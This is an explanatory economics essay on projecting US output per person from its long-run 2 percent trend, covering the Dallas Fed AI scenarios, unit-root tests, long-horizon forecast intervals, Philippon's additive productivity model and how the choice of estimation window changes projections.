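# Extrapolating long-run growth in output per person, and what it implies for the value of a new technology

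## The 2 percent trend and the conclusions drawn from it

Output per person, or GDP per capita, is a country's real (inflation-adjusted) gross domestic product divided by its population. Economists use it as a rough measure of living standards. In the United States it has grown by an average of about 2 percent a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, it looks like a straight line. People extend that line to forecast incomes decades ahead, to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will make little difference to those incomes, or to estimate what AI will be worth.

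Two related measures come up in the same discussions. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Output per person equals labour productivity multiplied by the hours worked per member of the population, so the two grow at the same rate only while hours per person hold steady. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured quantities of labour and capital leave unexplained. The Stanford economist Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, writes it into a production function:

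Y = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of physical capital such as machines and buildings, H is labour weighted by skill, and α is a number between zero and one. If K and H both grow by 1 percent, output grows by 1 percent too, and any growth beyond that counts as TFP growth. Because TFP is a residual, it combines new inventions with better management, better allocation of workers and measurement error. Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and Jones attributes 2.0 points of that to TFP, including the effect of the investment it brings about.

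Technology affects the trend mostly through that residual. The inventions most likely to have changed it are general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The usual examples are electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Much of the argument about AI is over whether it is also a general-purpose technology and what would follow if it were.

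### The American series since 1870

Jones puts American output per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 prices, a nearly 17-fold rise. At exactly 2 percent a year, output per person doubles about every 35 years (70 divided by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time). Over 150 years, it rises about twentyfold (1.02^150 ≈ 19.5).

On an ordinary chart, such a series curves upward ever more steeply, because 2 percent growth adds $60 a year at the start and more than $1,000 at the end. Economists therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, so the step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. An exponential trend, which grows at a constant percentage rate, then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

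The fit is good enough that Jones, in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), counts the chart among his favourites in economics. The one large departure is the Depression, when output per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years. By 1939 it was passing its previous peak, and a decade later it was growing steadily again. Recent growth is close to the trend. In the third quarter of 2026, output per person was 1.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the first official estimate in FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026).

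Still, a logarithmic chart of a 17-fold rise makes long periods of faster and slower growth look like small deviations from the trend. Growth averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Compounded over 59 years, the lower rate multiplies income by 2.8 and the higher one by 3.7. Within the later period, growth averaged 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973, 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995, and 2.13 percent from 1995 to 2007.

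Some of the difference may not be real. The figures from 1929 onward come from official national accounts, while those for earlier years come from historical reconstructions, such as those by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, note that the faster growth after 1929 partly reflects better price indexes and the decision to count some intellectual investment as output.

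### How the line is extended

The usual method starts by taking the logarithm of output per person in each year and fitting a straight line through the results:

ln(y) = a + b × t

In this equation, y is output per person, t is the year, and a and b are the two numbers that make the line pass as close as possible to all the points. The World Bank's *Methodologies* page converts the slope, b, into a yearly growth rate using r = e^b − 1. To project output per person, the forecaster puts a future year in for t and undoes the logarithm.

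A quicker method uses only the first and last years. The rise from $3,000 to $50,000 in 144 years gives (50,000 / 3,000)^(1/144) − 1, or 1.97 percent a year. A boom or slump in either year distorts the result, so Jones measures from one business-cycle peak to another. The fitted line uses every year, but its slope may differ from the actual growth rate between any two dates.

The forecaster also has to choose where the extension begins. Suppose output today is 5 percent below the fitted line. Extending the line means predicting that the economy will make up the lost ground, while applying the same growth rate to today's output means predicting that it never will. Both forecasts are called "the trend", but they differ by 5 percent in every future year.

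The equation has time as its only explanatory variable and no terms for inventions, schooling, population or investment, so the slope reflects the combined effect of everything that influenced growth.

### Level effects and growth effects

A technology can raise output in two ways that are easy to confuse while they are happening. A level effect makes output permanently higher by some percentage, while a growth effect raises the yearly growth rate. Suppose an economy has output of 100 and would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. An invention that raises output by 10 percent, phased in over ten years, has a level effect. One that raises the growth rate from 2 to 2.5 percent for good has a growth effect.

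| Years from now | Neither invention | 10 percent level effect | Half-point growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 128 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 344 |
| 100 | 724 | 797 | 1,181 |

The level effect looks larger for the first ten years, because growth runs at almost 3 percent while the invention spreads. Growth then returns to 2 percent. The growth effect overtakes the level effect about 20 years in, and the gap keeps widening. On a logarithmic chart, the level effect ends up as a line parallel to the old one and a little above it, while the growth effect is a steeper line. A decade of fast growth is not enough to identify which effect is under way.

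### The Dallas Fed chart

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a short article by Wynne and Derr published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in June 2025, contains a widely shared projection that charts American output per person from 1870 to 2024 and draws four possible continuations to 2050.

An orange line continues the historical trend, estimated at 1.9 percent a year. At that rate, output per person in 2050 would be 63 percent higher than in 2024. A green line shows the path if AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points for ten years. The other two curves show a "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and change the economy rapidly and unpredictably. Output shoots upward in the benign version as scarcity ends, and falls to zero in the other as humanity dies out.

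The green line barely separates from the orange one. If hours worked per person do not change, output per person grows by 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.9 percent for ten years. The ratio of the two paths after a decade is (1.022 / 1.019)^10, or about 1.03. Both paths then grow at 1.9 percent, so the gap stays at 3 percent through 2050 and beyond, which makes it a level effect. Output per person in late 2026 is about $71,800 in 2017 prices, based on the figure in *US Real GDP Per Capita* on Multpl, a site that republishes official data. The trend would raise that to about $113,000 in 2050. A 3 percent gain would then be about $3,400, consistent with Wynne and Derr's "only a few thousand dollars".

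So the small gap comes from the assumed size and duration of the boost, not from 150 years of steady growth. Wynne and Derr took their 0.3 points from the low end of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, which runs up to 3.0 points with a median of 1.5. In the same calculation, a boost of 1.5 points leaves output about 16 percent above trend in 2050, and a boost of 3.0 points leaves it 34 percent above. A permanent boost of 0.3 points would leave output 8 percent above trend in 2050 and 25 percent above in 2100.

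The trend is only approximate, and rounding the historical growth rate to 2.0 percent instead of 1.9 raises the 2050 projection by 2.6 percent, almost as much as the 3 percent that AI is assumed to contribute.

Wynne and Derr offered the green line as what a more reasonable scenario "might be", but press accounts presented it as more certain. In his Financial Times column *Who's right about AI*, Thornhill called it the researchers' "central forecast" and gave the boosted growth rate as 2.1 percent, although 1.9 plus 0.3 makes 2.2. Growth of 2.1 percent for ten years would leave a gap of only 2 percent.

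Wynne and Derr label both singularity curves hypothetical and write that little empirical evidence would justify putting much weight on either. The political scientist Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected to including them because no model or regression lies behind them. The objection is fair. The height of the red curve in 2040, for example, carries no information, and a reader who averages the four lines to get an expected value is averaging two calculations with two illustrations. But the lack of a model behind these curves is not evidence against very fast growth, which economists can and do model. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, derive growth of 15 percent a year by 2030 in their "extreme" scenario, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and less than half a percentage point of extra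 growth in their "modest" one.

### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from the 2 percent trend, often without noticing when they move from one to another. The first is that output per person will stay on the trend, the second is that a new technology will therefore change little, and the third is that the technology's total value can be read from the trend line.

The most natural of these conclusions is that growth will stay on the trend line. In his 2023 paper, Jones calls projecting 2 percent growth "a simple forecast" with a very good historical record, before giving reasons for caution. Fernald and Jones call it a "tempting conclusion". The projection also assumes that the forces behind past growth, whatever they were, will keep adding up to about the same total. The fitted line does not justify this assumption, because its only explanatory variable is time. Other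 rich countries show that the assumption can fail. Japanese output per person reached 86 percent of the American level in 1995 and had slipped to 75 percent by the time Fernald and Jones wrote. In standard theory, a financial crisis should not do lasting damage of that sort. America's recovery from the Depression fits the theory, but Japan's experience after 1990 does not.

Some go further and infer that AI should not change the growth trend, because electricity and computers hardly changed it. This inference also assumes that AI resembles those technologies in the size and speed of its effects. Timothy Taylor, who edits an economics journal, starts from the 2 percent chart in an August 2026 post on the blog Conversable Economist and expects AI's effect on growth to be "modest for a decade or two", though Taylor also has a separate argument about bottlenecks. Jones, whose chart Taylor reproduces,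 accepts in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that earlier inventions left long-run growth at about 2 percent but still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up.

"Change little" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the growth rate or to the level of output per person. The productivity economist Syverson (2026) writes that past general-purpose technologies did speed up productivity growth. This can be consistent with the straight line, because a level effect produces several years of faster growth before growth returns to its old rate. A technology can therefore make everyone permanently richer without changing the long-run growth rate, and someone who looks only at that rate will miss the gain.

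Of the conclusions drawn from the chart, an estimate of AI's value depends on the strongest assumption. *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, an article on the personal-finance site Moneywise, converts the gap between the Dallas Fed's green and orange lines into roughly $2,900 per American a year by 2050, or more than $1 trillion a year for the country. That gap is the value of AI only if output would have followed the orange line without AI. Economists call such a course a counterfactual path, and nobody ever observes it.

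Moneywise describes the orange line as trend growth with no AI effect. Wynne and Derr describe it as a future in which AI is the latest in a series of technologies that keep living standards rising at their historical rate. On their description, the trend already includes AI's effect. Suppose growth would have fallen to 1.5 percent a year from 2024 without AI, but stays at 1.9 percent with it. Output in 2050 is then on the orange line and the chart shows no gap, even though AI has made the country 11 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. The gap can also overstate AI's effect. If growth would have picked up without AI, some of the gap is due to other causes.

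A valuation therefore has to state and defend its comparison path. Jones at least states one in slides for a February 2026 talk on AI and the economy, which show simulated incomes as multiples of a line labelled "initial trend". Those multiples measure what AI adds only if incomes would have followed that line without it. Converting yearly gains into a present value also requires a discount rate.

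## Statistical tests of whether growth is exponential

The two ways of extending the trend differ on whether an economy returns to its earlier path after a recession. Economists have been testing this against historical data since the early 1980s. A newer dispute is over whether productivity grows at a constant percentage rate at all.

### What a shock does to later output

In a trend-stationary model, output heads back to a fixed line after every shock:

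ln(y_t) = a + b × t + u_t

u_t = ρ × u_(t−1) + e_t

Here y_t is output per person in year t, u_t is its gap from the line, and e_t is that year's shock. ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's gap that remains this year. If ρ is 0.8, about a tenth of a gap remains after ten years.

A random walk with drift has no line to return to:

ln(y_t) = ln(y_(t−1)) + b + e_t

Each year, output per person grows from its previous level by the average growth rate, b, plus a new shock. A loss of 5 percent this year therefore lowers the expected path by 5 percent permanently.

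The forecasts differ little a year ahead but a great deal 50 years ahead. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, a measure of their typical size. In the trend-stationary model, the standard deviation of the forecast error h years ahead is σ × √((1 − ρ^(2h)) / (1 − ρ²)), which soon levels off. In the random walk it is σ × √h, which keeps growing. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, put the standard deviation of yearly growth in American output per person at 2.4 percent for 1947 to 2014. If σ is 2.4 percent in both models and ρ is 0.8, the standard deviation of the forecast error one year ahead is 2.4 percent in both. Fifty years ahead, it is about 4 percent in the trend-stationary model and 17 percent in the random walk.

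| Years ahead | Trend-stationary | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| 50 | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 24.0% |

Both columns assume that the forecaster knows b, the average growth rate, exactly. If the estimate of b is wrong by half a percentage point, either forecast will be off by a further 28 percent after 50 years, so over long horizons a small error in b can matter more than the choice between the models.

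Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, tested 14 long American series, including real output per person from 1909 to 1970. They regressed each series on its own previous value and a time trend, then checked whether ρ, the estimated coefficient on the previous value, was far enough below 1 to rule out a random walk. They could rule one out for only one series, the unemployment rate. Many economists concluded that shocks to output are largely permanent.

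But failing to rule out a random walk is weak evidence for one. If ρ were 0.95, half of every shock would fade within 14 years, and six decades of data contain only a handful of periods that long. A test on so little data can hardly distinguish 0.95 from 1, although the error in a forecast a century ahead would be about 8 percent if ρ were 0.95 and 24 percent if it were 1.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, retested the same series, allowing the trend line to break once, in 1929. For a separate postwar series, Perron allowed the line's slope to change after the 1973 oil shock. With the break included, Perron rejected the random walk for most of the series. On this account, the economy returns to its trend line after ordinary recessions, but once or twice a century an event shifts the line itself.

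Perron chose those dates knowing the history, which makes a good fit easier. Zivot and Andrews (1992) estimated the break date from the data and found less evidence against the random walk for many of the series, but more evidence against it for a few, including real output. Forecasts from a broken trend line have narrow error bands only if the line doesn't break again, and an economist using the method in 1928 could not have included the 1929 break.

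In other countries the slope changed as well as the level. Ben-David and Papell (1995), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and Steady State Growth*, ran break tests on up to 130 years of data for 16 countries. Most had grown fairly steadily for decades until a sudden drop in output, typically in a war or the Depression. Afterwards, output per person in most of them grew about twice as fast as before. This can't have been only recovery, because growth stayed that fast long after output per person had passed its old path.

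In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995), Jones found no large persistent changes in the US growth rate. But the US record may not be uniform. *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts*, an Equitable Growth blog post, compares simple projections of total output as they would have been made at different dates. The projections changed much less through the Depression and the Second World War than in the two decades before the post, when the news about growth was very bad. If output always returned to its trend line, a slump would barely affect projections for the distant future, which fits the earlier period but not the years after 2000.

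### Intervals for 50 to 100 years ahead

Müller and Watson avoid having to choose between the two models. They forecast average growth over the next h years and use only the slow movements in the data, the swings that take about 11 years or longer, since quarterly ups and downs carry little information about the next half-century. If growth varies around a fixed average, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

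s × √(1/T + 1/h)

where s measures the long-run variability of growth and T is the number of years of data. The 1/h term is luck in the future, which averages out over a longer horizon. The 1/T term is uncertainty about the average itself, and waiting does nothing to reduce it.

They then relax the assumption of a fixed average. In some versions of their model the average growth rate wanders, which widens the intervals. In others, slow decades tend to follow fast ones, which is a step towards trend-stationarity and narrows the intervals. American output per person shows some sign of the second pattern. The table gives their intervals for average yearly growth in American output per person, using data from 1947 to 2014. Most of the columns average over the degrees of persistence they consider, but in the last column they widen the 90 percent interval until it holds for every one.

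| Years ahead | 67% interval | 90% interval | Enlarged 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 25 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 2.8 | −0.6 to 2.9 |
| 75 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 2.7 | −0.9 to 3.2 |

Over 75 years, the two ends of the 67 percent interval compound to very different levels of output per person. Growth of 1.5 percent a year would triple it, and growth of 2.4 percent would multiply it almost sixfold. At the rate at the bottom of the last column, output per person would halve.

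Müller and Watson also show how much a forecast interval depends on the period the data cover. With data from 1901 to 1946, the simple formula gives a 67 percent interval of 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year for the following 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1 percent. If the forecaster had known how calm the postwar economy would be, the interval would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. Müller and Watson call the wide interval implausible in hindsight but arguably sensible in 1946, when many forecasters expected a return to the economic conditions of the 1930s.

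A later model gives a wider interval for the United States. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) fits a single model to data for 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. Its 67 percent interval for American growth is 0.6 to 2.7 percent a year over the next 50 years and 0.7 to 2.6 percent over the next 100. Over a century, income would double at the low end and rise about 13-fold at the high end.

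Much of the interval's width comes from letting the underlying growth rate of the rich countries drift, and 118 years of data contain almost no information about how far it drifts. The estimate of drift ended up close to the assumption Müller and colleagues started with, so the interval partly reflects their judgement. When they assumed less drift, the interval narrowed and the central forecast rose, because the model then gave less weight to the slow growth of the last 25 years.

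The joint model does have advantages over the separate forecasts that Müller and colleagues made for each country from its own history alone. Its intervals are usually narrower, and it avoids some of the separate forecasts' absurd results, such as South Korea being more than six times as rich as the United States a century from now. Müller and colleagues also tested the joint model by running it on data ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997. The 1977 forecasts were too optimistic about where individual countries would stand relative to the rich-country path, and about half the countries landed in the bottom quarter of their range. The 1987 and 1997 forecasts did reasonably well.

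*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) gives a median forecast for growth in world income per person of 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth within one standard deviation of the median, from 1.0 to 3.2 percent a year, would bring income per person in 2100 to between 2.4 and 17 times its 2010 level.

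*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tests forecast intervals on long-run data from a range of countries, at horizons of up to 50 years. For growth in output per person, several methods produced 68 percent intervals that contained the outcome about 68 percent of the time in the median country. The success rate varied a good deal between countries, so the result supports the methods in general more than their use for any one economy.

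### Philippon's additive model

Both the trend-stationary model and the random walk are exponential. In each, the logarithm of output rises by b in an average year, and a test between them can't show whether that shared assumption is right. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, tests it for TFP. If A is TFP today, the rival forecasts for h years ahead are:

Exponential: A × (1 + g)^h

Additive: A + c × h

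Under the exponential model, TFP grows by a constant percentage, g. Under the additive model, it grows by a constant amount, c, so the percentage growth rate falls as TFP rises.

Philippon fits an additive model and an exponential model to American TFP data from 1947 to 1983, then projects both to 2019. The two models fit the data up to 1983 about equally well. After that, actual TFP stays close to the additive projection and falls further and further below the exponential one.

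Measured relative to its 1947 level, TFP has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then. A separate series for American business, built by the economist John Fernald, gives 0.0276. With a constant annual increase of 0.0245, the growth rate falls from 2.45 percent in 1947 to about 1.2 percent by the late 1980s and 0.9 percent by 2019. TFP reaches 1.88 times its 1947 level in 1983 and 2.76 times in 2019. An exponential curve through the 1947 and 1983 values would reach 3.54 in 2019, which is 28 percent too high.

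On the additive view, the United States has had no productivity slowdown, although economists usually describe its falling growth rate as one and look for causes. The euro area and Japan have slowed even on this view. In units of American TFP in 1947, the euro area's yearly increase in TFP fell from 0.037 before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012.

According to a calculation in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), the later version of the argument, it takes about a decade to tell exponential growth from linear growth. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Stanford economist.) Starting from 1, an exponential path and a straight line with the same initial growth rate g differ after t years by roughly (g × t)² / 2. If g is 2 percent and the noise in measured TFP has a standard deviation of 1 percent, the gap reaches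 two standard deviations only after 10 years.

Splitting the data at 1983 could have been a lucky choice, so Philippon repeated the exercise for every possible starting year. In each year, the forecaster updates the estimate of c or g by moving it 5 percent of the way towards the latest observation, then forecasts 10 or 20 years ahead. The table gives the typical errors (root mean square) as a percentage of average TFP over the period.

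| Forecasts of TFP | Additive | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 10 years ahead, 1890–2019 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| United States, 20 years ahead, 1890–2019 | 14.5 | 20.9 |
| 23 countries, 10 years ahead, 1890–2019 | 13.0 | 17.1 |
| 23 countries, 10 years ahead, 1950–2019 | 10.2 | 16.2 |

The additive forecasts did better in all 23 countries. The US results deserve more weight than the overall count because countries catching up with the technological leader slow down as they get closer, even if the leader's own TFP grows exponentially. Taiwan's TFP, for example, rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017 along something close to a straight line, but this is weak evidence about growth at the frontier. The additive advantage is smaller for the United States, which Philippon takes to have been at the frontier throughout the postwar period. It grows with the forecast horizon, as it should if the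 exponential curve bends too much.

### Why the gains in output per person still grow

Income can grow by increasing amounts even when TFP growth is additive. If we leave out skill, the production function used earlier gives output per hour as A × k^α, where k is capital per hour worked. Firms buy equipment until one more machine would no longer pay for itself, and better technology makes more machines worth buying. In the standard model, k^(1−α) therefore rises in proportion to A. Substituting for k makes output per hour proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), or A^1.5 when α is one third.

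A quantity that rises in a straight line curves upward when raised to the power 1.5. For example, if TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.0245 each year, TFP raised to the power 1.5 grows by a larger amount each year.

| Years since 1947 | TFP | Output per hour | Gain in the next year | Growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.037 | 3.7% |
| 40 | 1.98 | 2.79 | 0.052 | 1.9% |
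| 80 | 2.96 | 5.09 | 0.063 | 1.2% |
| 120 | 3.94 | 7.82 | 0.073 | 0.9% |

The yearly gain doubles over 120 years while the growth rate falls by three quarters. If hours per person hold steady, output per person also rises by a larger amount each year, while its growth rate falls towards zero.

The familiar chart of output per person is weak evidence that growth is exponential, because almost any growth model produces an upward curve. Philippon fitted an exponential and a quadratic curve to 130 years of American data, and the quadratic fitted slightly better. By the end of the period, the exponential curve missed actual output per person by about $8,000, or 13 percent, an error that looks small on a logarithmic scale.

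The TFP measure that rises in a straight line counts better education as part of technology. Fernald's data fit equally well if education is counted separately and technology makes each unit of skilled labour more productive by a constant amount each year. In that case, the gains grow only while the workforce becomes better educated. Philippon accepts that growth could be slower than the additive model implies if the twentieth century's rise in schooling cannot be repeated.

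### The forecast for 2060

Philippon holds population constant in the forecast from 2020 to 2060, so total output and output per person rise by the same factor. This factor is the growth factor of TFP raised to the power 1.5, to allow for the extra capital. The exponential forecaster estimates TFP growth at 1.2 percent a year and expects output to rise by a factor of 1.012^(40 × 1.5), or about 2.0. The additive forecaster estimates that TFP, which is 3 in 2020 on Fernald's data, rises by 0.027 a year. This forecaster therefore expects TFP to rise by 40 × 0.027 / 3, or 36 percent, and output to rise by a factor of 1.36^1.5, or 1.59.

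The exponential model forecasts growth by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, and the additive model by a factor of 1.42 to 1.76, allowing two standard errors either side. The exponential range is as wide as all of American output in 2020, about $21 trillion, and Philippon doubts that anyone could use such a forecast. Extending the 2 percent trend would give a factor of 2.2, which is well inside the exponential range and well above the additive one.

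A narrow range is an advantage only if it reflects the actual uncertainty. Both ranges assume that the model is right and that only the size of g or c is uncertain. The two central forecasts are equivalent to yearly growth of about 1.8 and 1.2 percent, both well inside the interval of 0.6 to 2.7 percent that Müller and colleagues give for the next 50 years. Someone who doesn't know which model is right, or whether the trend will shift, should use a range closer in width to theirs.

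### The objection about noise, and the reply

Philippon's critics pointed out that the two models differ in how they treat noise as well as in the shape of the trend. In the simplest exponential model, a typical shock is a constant percentage of TFP. In the additive model, it is a constant amount, so it shrinks as a percentage while TFP rises. The standard deviation of yearly American TFP growth fell from 4.9 percent before the Second World War to 1.5 percent after it, while the standard deviation of the yearly change in the level of TFP stayed about the same. Philippon presents this as a point in favour of the additive model, which explains the fall in volatility without further assumptions. But economists have other explanations for the steadier growth, including better statistics, and the additive model's trend could still be wrong even if it describes the noise correctly.

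A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the observed data under one model by their probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Philippon reported forecast errors but not likelihoods. Critics who calculated the ratio for American TFP since 1954 got about 50 in favour of the additive model, enough to move someone from even odds to 98 percent. When they let the noise shrink over time in both models, the ratio fell to about 1.6, which moves even odds only to 61 percent. Nearly all of the apparent evidence about the trend had therefore come from how the models treated the noise.

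In their 2026 paper, Callum Jones and colleagues respond to the critics on the critics' own terms. They let c and g drift from year to year, so neither model requires a constant value. For each year from 1890 to 2022, except 1942 to 1946, they calculate the probability that each model would have assigned to the TFP level observed ten years later. They start with 90 percent confidence in the exponential model and update that confidence with each result.

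Until about 1970 the weight on the additive model stays near its starting value of 10 percent. Growth before the First World War was too slow for the curvature to show, and the acceleration of the 1930s looks exponential without the later data. Robert Solow's 1957 study of TFP used data for 1909 to 1949, which barely change the odds. From the 1970s the weight on the additive model climbs, dips in the 2000s when productivity growth picked up, and ends close to 100 percent.

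To address the objection about noise, they let the volatility of both models change three times, at dates estimated from the data. The additive model still gets nearly all the weight. It also does so when the trend can break twice in each model, and when the exponential model is allowed one more break than the additive model. They also compare ten-year point forecasts, which ignore the predicted spread of outcomes. With TFP set at 1 in 1890, the typical error is 0.26 for the additive model and 0.40 for the exponential model.

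The same country's data give 61 percent in one calculation and nearly 100 percent in the other partly because the critics scored forecasts one year ahead. Over a single year, growth by a constant amount and growth by a constant percentage predict almost the same output, and the difference is lost in the noise. Ten-year forecasts make the curvature easier to see, so they are a better test for long-run forecasting.

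The forecasts also overlap. A forecast from 1980 to 1990 and one from 1981 to 1991 share nine years of history, so adding up their scores as if they were independent exaggerates the evidence. Callum Jones and colleagues slow the updating to a quarter of its normal speed, partly because standard methods give a false sense of precision. This helps, but the years since the break of the 1930s still contain only about nine separate decades. The additive model has the better postwar forecasting record, but "close to 100 percent" overstates how secure that record is.

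The additive model also does better than the exponential model in almost every other country. Callum Jones and colleagues name Ireland, where multinational companies distort GDP, as the exception, but in their table of forecast errors the exception is Greece. The two models perform about equally for China, because its TFP stagnated until about 1980 and then grew rapidly.

Ten-year productivity forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made between 1992 and 2022, reportedly fit the additive model much better than the exponential one. This supports the additive model less than it seems to, because a forecaster who believes in exponential growth but keeps lowering the expected rate would produce much the same forecasts.

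The exponential and additive models are special cases of a model in which the yearly increase in TFP (A) is proportional to A^φ. Growth is exponential if φ is 1 and additive if φ is 0, but other values are possible. If φ is one half, for example, TFP follows a quadratic curve. Callum Jones and colleagues think φ is close to zero for the economy as a whole, but they concede that they could not reject models that curve less strongly than the exponential, so the evidence against exponential growth is stronger than the evidence for exactly linear growth.

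### Breaks over longer spans

No single straight line fits the whole TFP record. American TFP rose by 0.017 of its 1890 level a year from 1890 to the early 1930s, and by 0.057 of that level a year afterwards. The formal test dates the break to 1933, though any date from the late 1920s to the start of the war would also fit, and Philippon connects it with the spread of electricity and the combustion engine. For earlier centuries, he uses British output per person raised to the power two thirds as a stand-in for TFP, on assumptions he calls "heroic", and finds breaks around 1650 and 1830.

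Critics object that breaks make the additive model too easy to fit. With three break dates, four slopes and four levels of volatility, it has 11 adjustable numbers, against two for a plain exponential. When the critics gave an exponential model the same number of breaks, starting from the same dates, it fitted the long British series far better than the additive model did. They warned against trusting the exact ratio, which ran into the thousands, because the fitting procedure was not working well. They also simulated 133 years of truly exponential growth with realistic noise, and found that a line with one bend usually fitted the data better than an exponential curve did. The 2026 paper's tests with breaks start in 1890, so they do not answer the objection about earlier centuries.

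Philippon himself ends up with a hybrid. Within an era, TFP rises by a constant step. Each year there is a small probability, p, that a new general-purpose technology starts another era, with a new step whose size is proportional to the level TFP has reached by then:

expected step = (1 − p) × current step + p × ξ × A

Here ξ is the average size of a new step as a share of TFP. If p is 0, growth stays additive, and if p is 1, it is exponential. The breaks since 1650 suggest a p of 0.5 to 1 percent a year. Over several centuries the hybrid can curve upward much as an exponential does, so a straight line can predict the next 20 years better than an exponential even though it fits the last 300 years poorly.

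The models also differ in how long they imply the benefit of a technology lasts. Philippon calculates that if the American acceleration of the 1930s had come 20 years sooner, output today would be twice as large under the exponential model, because every later gain builds on the earlier one, and about 15 percent larger under the additive model. He finds the exponential model's result wildly implausible. He argues that growth can be exponential only if discoveries feed back into further discoveries. A microscope that leads to new medicines is not enough unless the medicines somehow lead to better microscopes. He can hardly imagine this happening in services "short of a true AI revolution".

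Philippon's forecast for 2060 does not allow for a break. If the probability of a break is between 0.5 and 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one between 2020 and 2060 is 18 to 33 percent, and the range of 1.42 to 1.76 would no longer apply after it. Forecasters would also not notice the break straight away; from the British data, Philippon estimates that a statistician watching the break of 1830 would not have recognised it until about 1850.

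## How the starting year changes the projection

A projection that assumes exponential growth still depends on the years used to measure the growth rate, which economists call the estimation window. Moving the first year of the window can change the measured rate by more than the 0.3 percentage points a year that Wynne and Derr assumed for AI.

### End points and fitted lines

In logarithms, the growth rate given by the end-point method, which uses only the first and last years, is

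g = (ln(y_last) − ln(y_first)) / (n − 1)

where y is output per person and n is the number of yearly figures. This is the plain average of all the yearly growth rates in the window, because the levels in between cancel out.

The slope of a line fitted by least squares is also an average of the yearly growth rates, but a weighted one. Growth between year k and year k + 1 has the weight

w = 6 × k × (n − k) / (n × (n² − 1))

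which is largest in the middle of the window and smallest at its ends. With 50 years of data, growth in the middle counts almost 13 times as much as growth in the first year.

A single unusual first or last year affects a fitted line less than it affects the end-point rate. If output is 5 percent above normal in only the last of 50 years, the end-point rate rises by 0.10 percentage points and the fitted slope by 0.01. But booms and slumps often last longer than a year. If output is 5 percent above normal for the whole of the last decade, the end-point rate again rises by 0.10 points, but the fitted slope rises by 0.09. A fitted line pivots around the middle of the data, so a run of high or low years at either end can change its slope about as much as it changes the end-point rate.

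### American growth from six starting years

The table applies the end-point method to American output per person. The figures from 1929 on are rounded estimates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in 2017 prices. The 1870 figure is worked back from 1929 using the growth rate of 1.76 percent a year that Jones gives for that period. All the projections start from the late 2026 level of about $71,800.

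| First year | Output per person that year | Yearly growth to 2026 | Projection for 2051 | Projection for 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | $3,500 | 1.96% | $117,000 | $190,000 |
| 1929 | $9,800 | 2.07% | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| 1933 | $7,000 | 2.53% | $134,000 | $250,000 |
| 1950 | $16,200 | 1.98% | $117,000 | $191,000 |
| 1973 | $28,800 | 1.74% | $111,000 | $170,000 |
| 2007 | $55,500 | 1.36% | $101,000 | $141,000 |

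The windows all end in the same year, but the highest projection for 2076 is 77 percent above the lowest. The highest comes from starting in 1933, at the bottom of the Depression, when output per person was 29 percent below its 1929 level on the official figures. That is a deeper fall than the "nearly 20 percent" Jones mentions. Growth since 1933 therefore includes a recovery that could not be repeated without another depression. Starting in 1929 instead lowers the projection by $50,000.

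The 2007 window has the opposite problem, because it begins at a peak just before the financial crisis. Starting in 2009 instead raises the growth rate from 1.36 to about 1.77 percent and adds more than $30,000 to projected output per person in 2076. Starting much earlier doesn't settle which rate to use either. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) starts the American series in 1820 and gets 1.7 percent.

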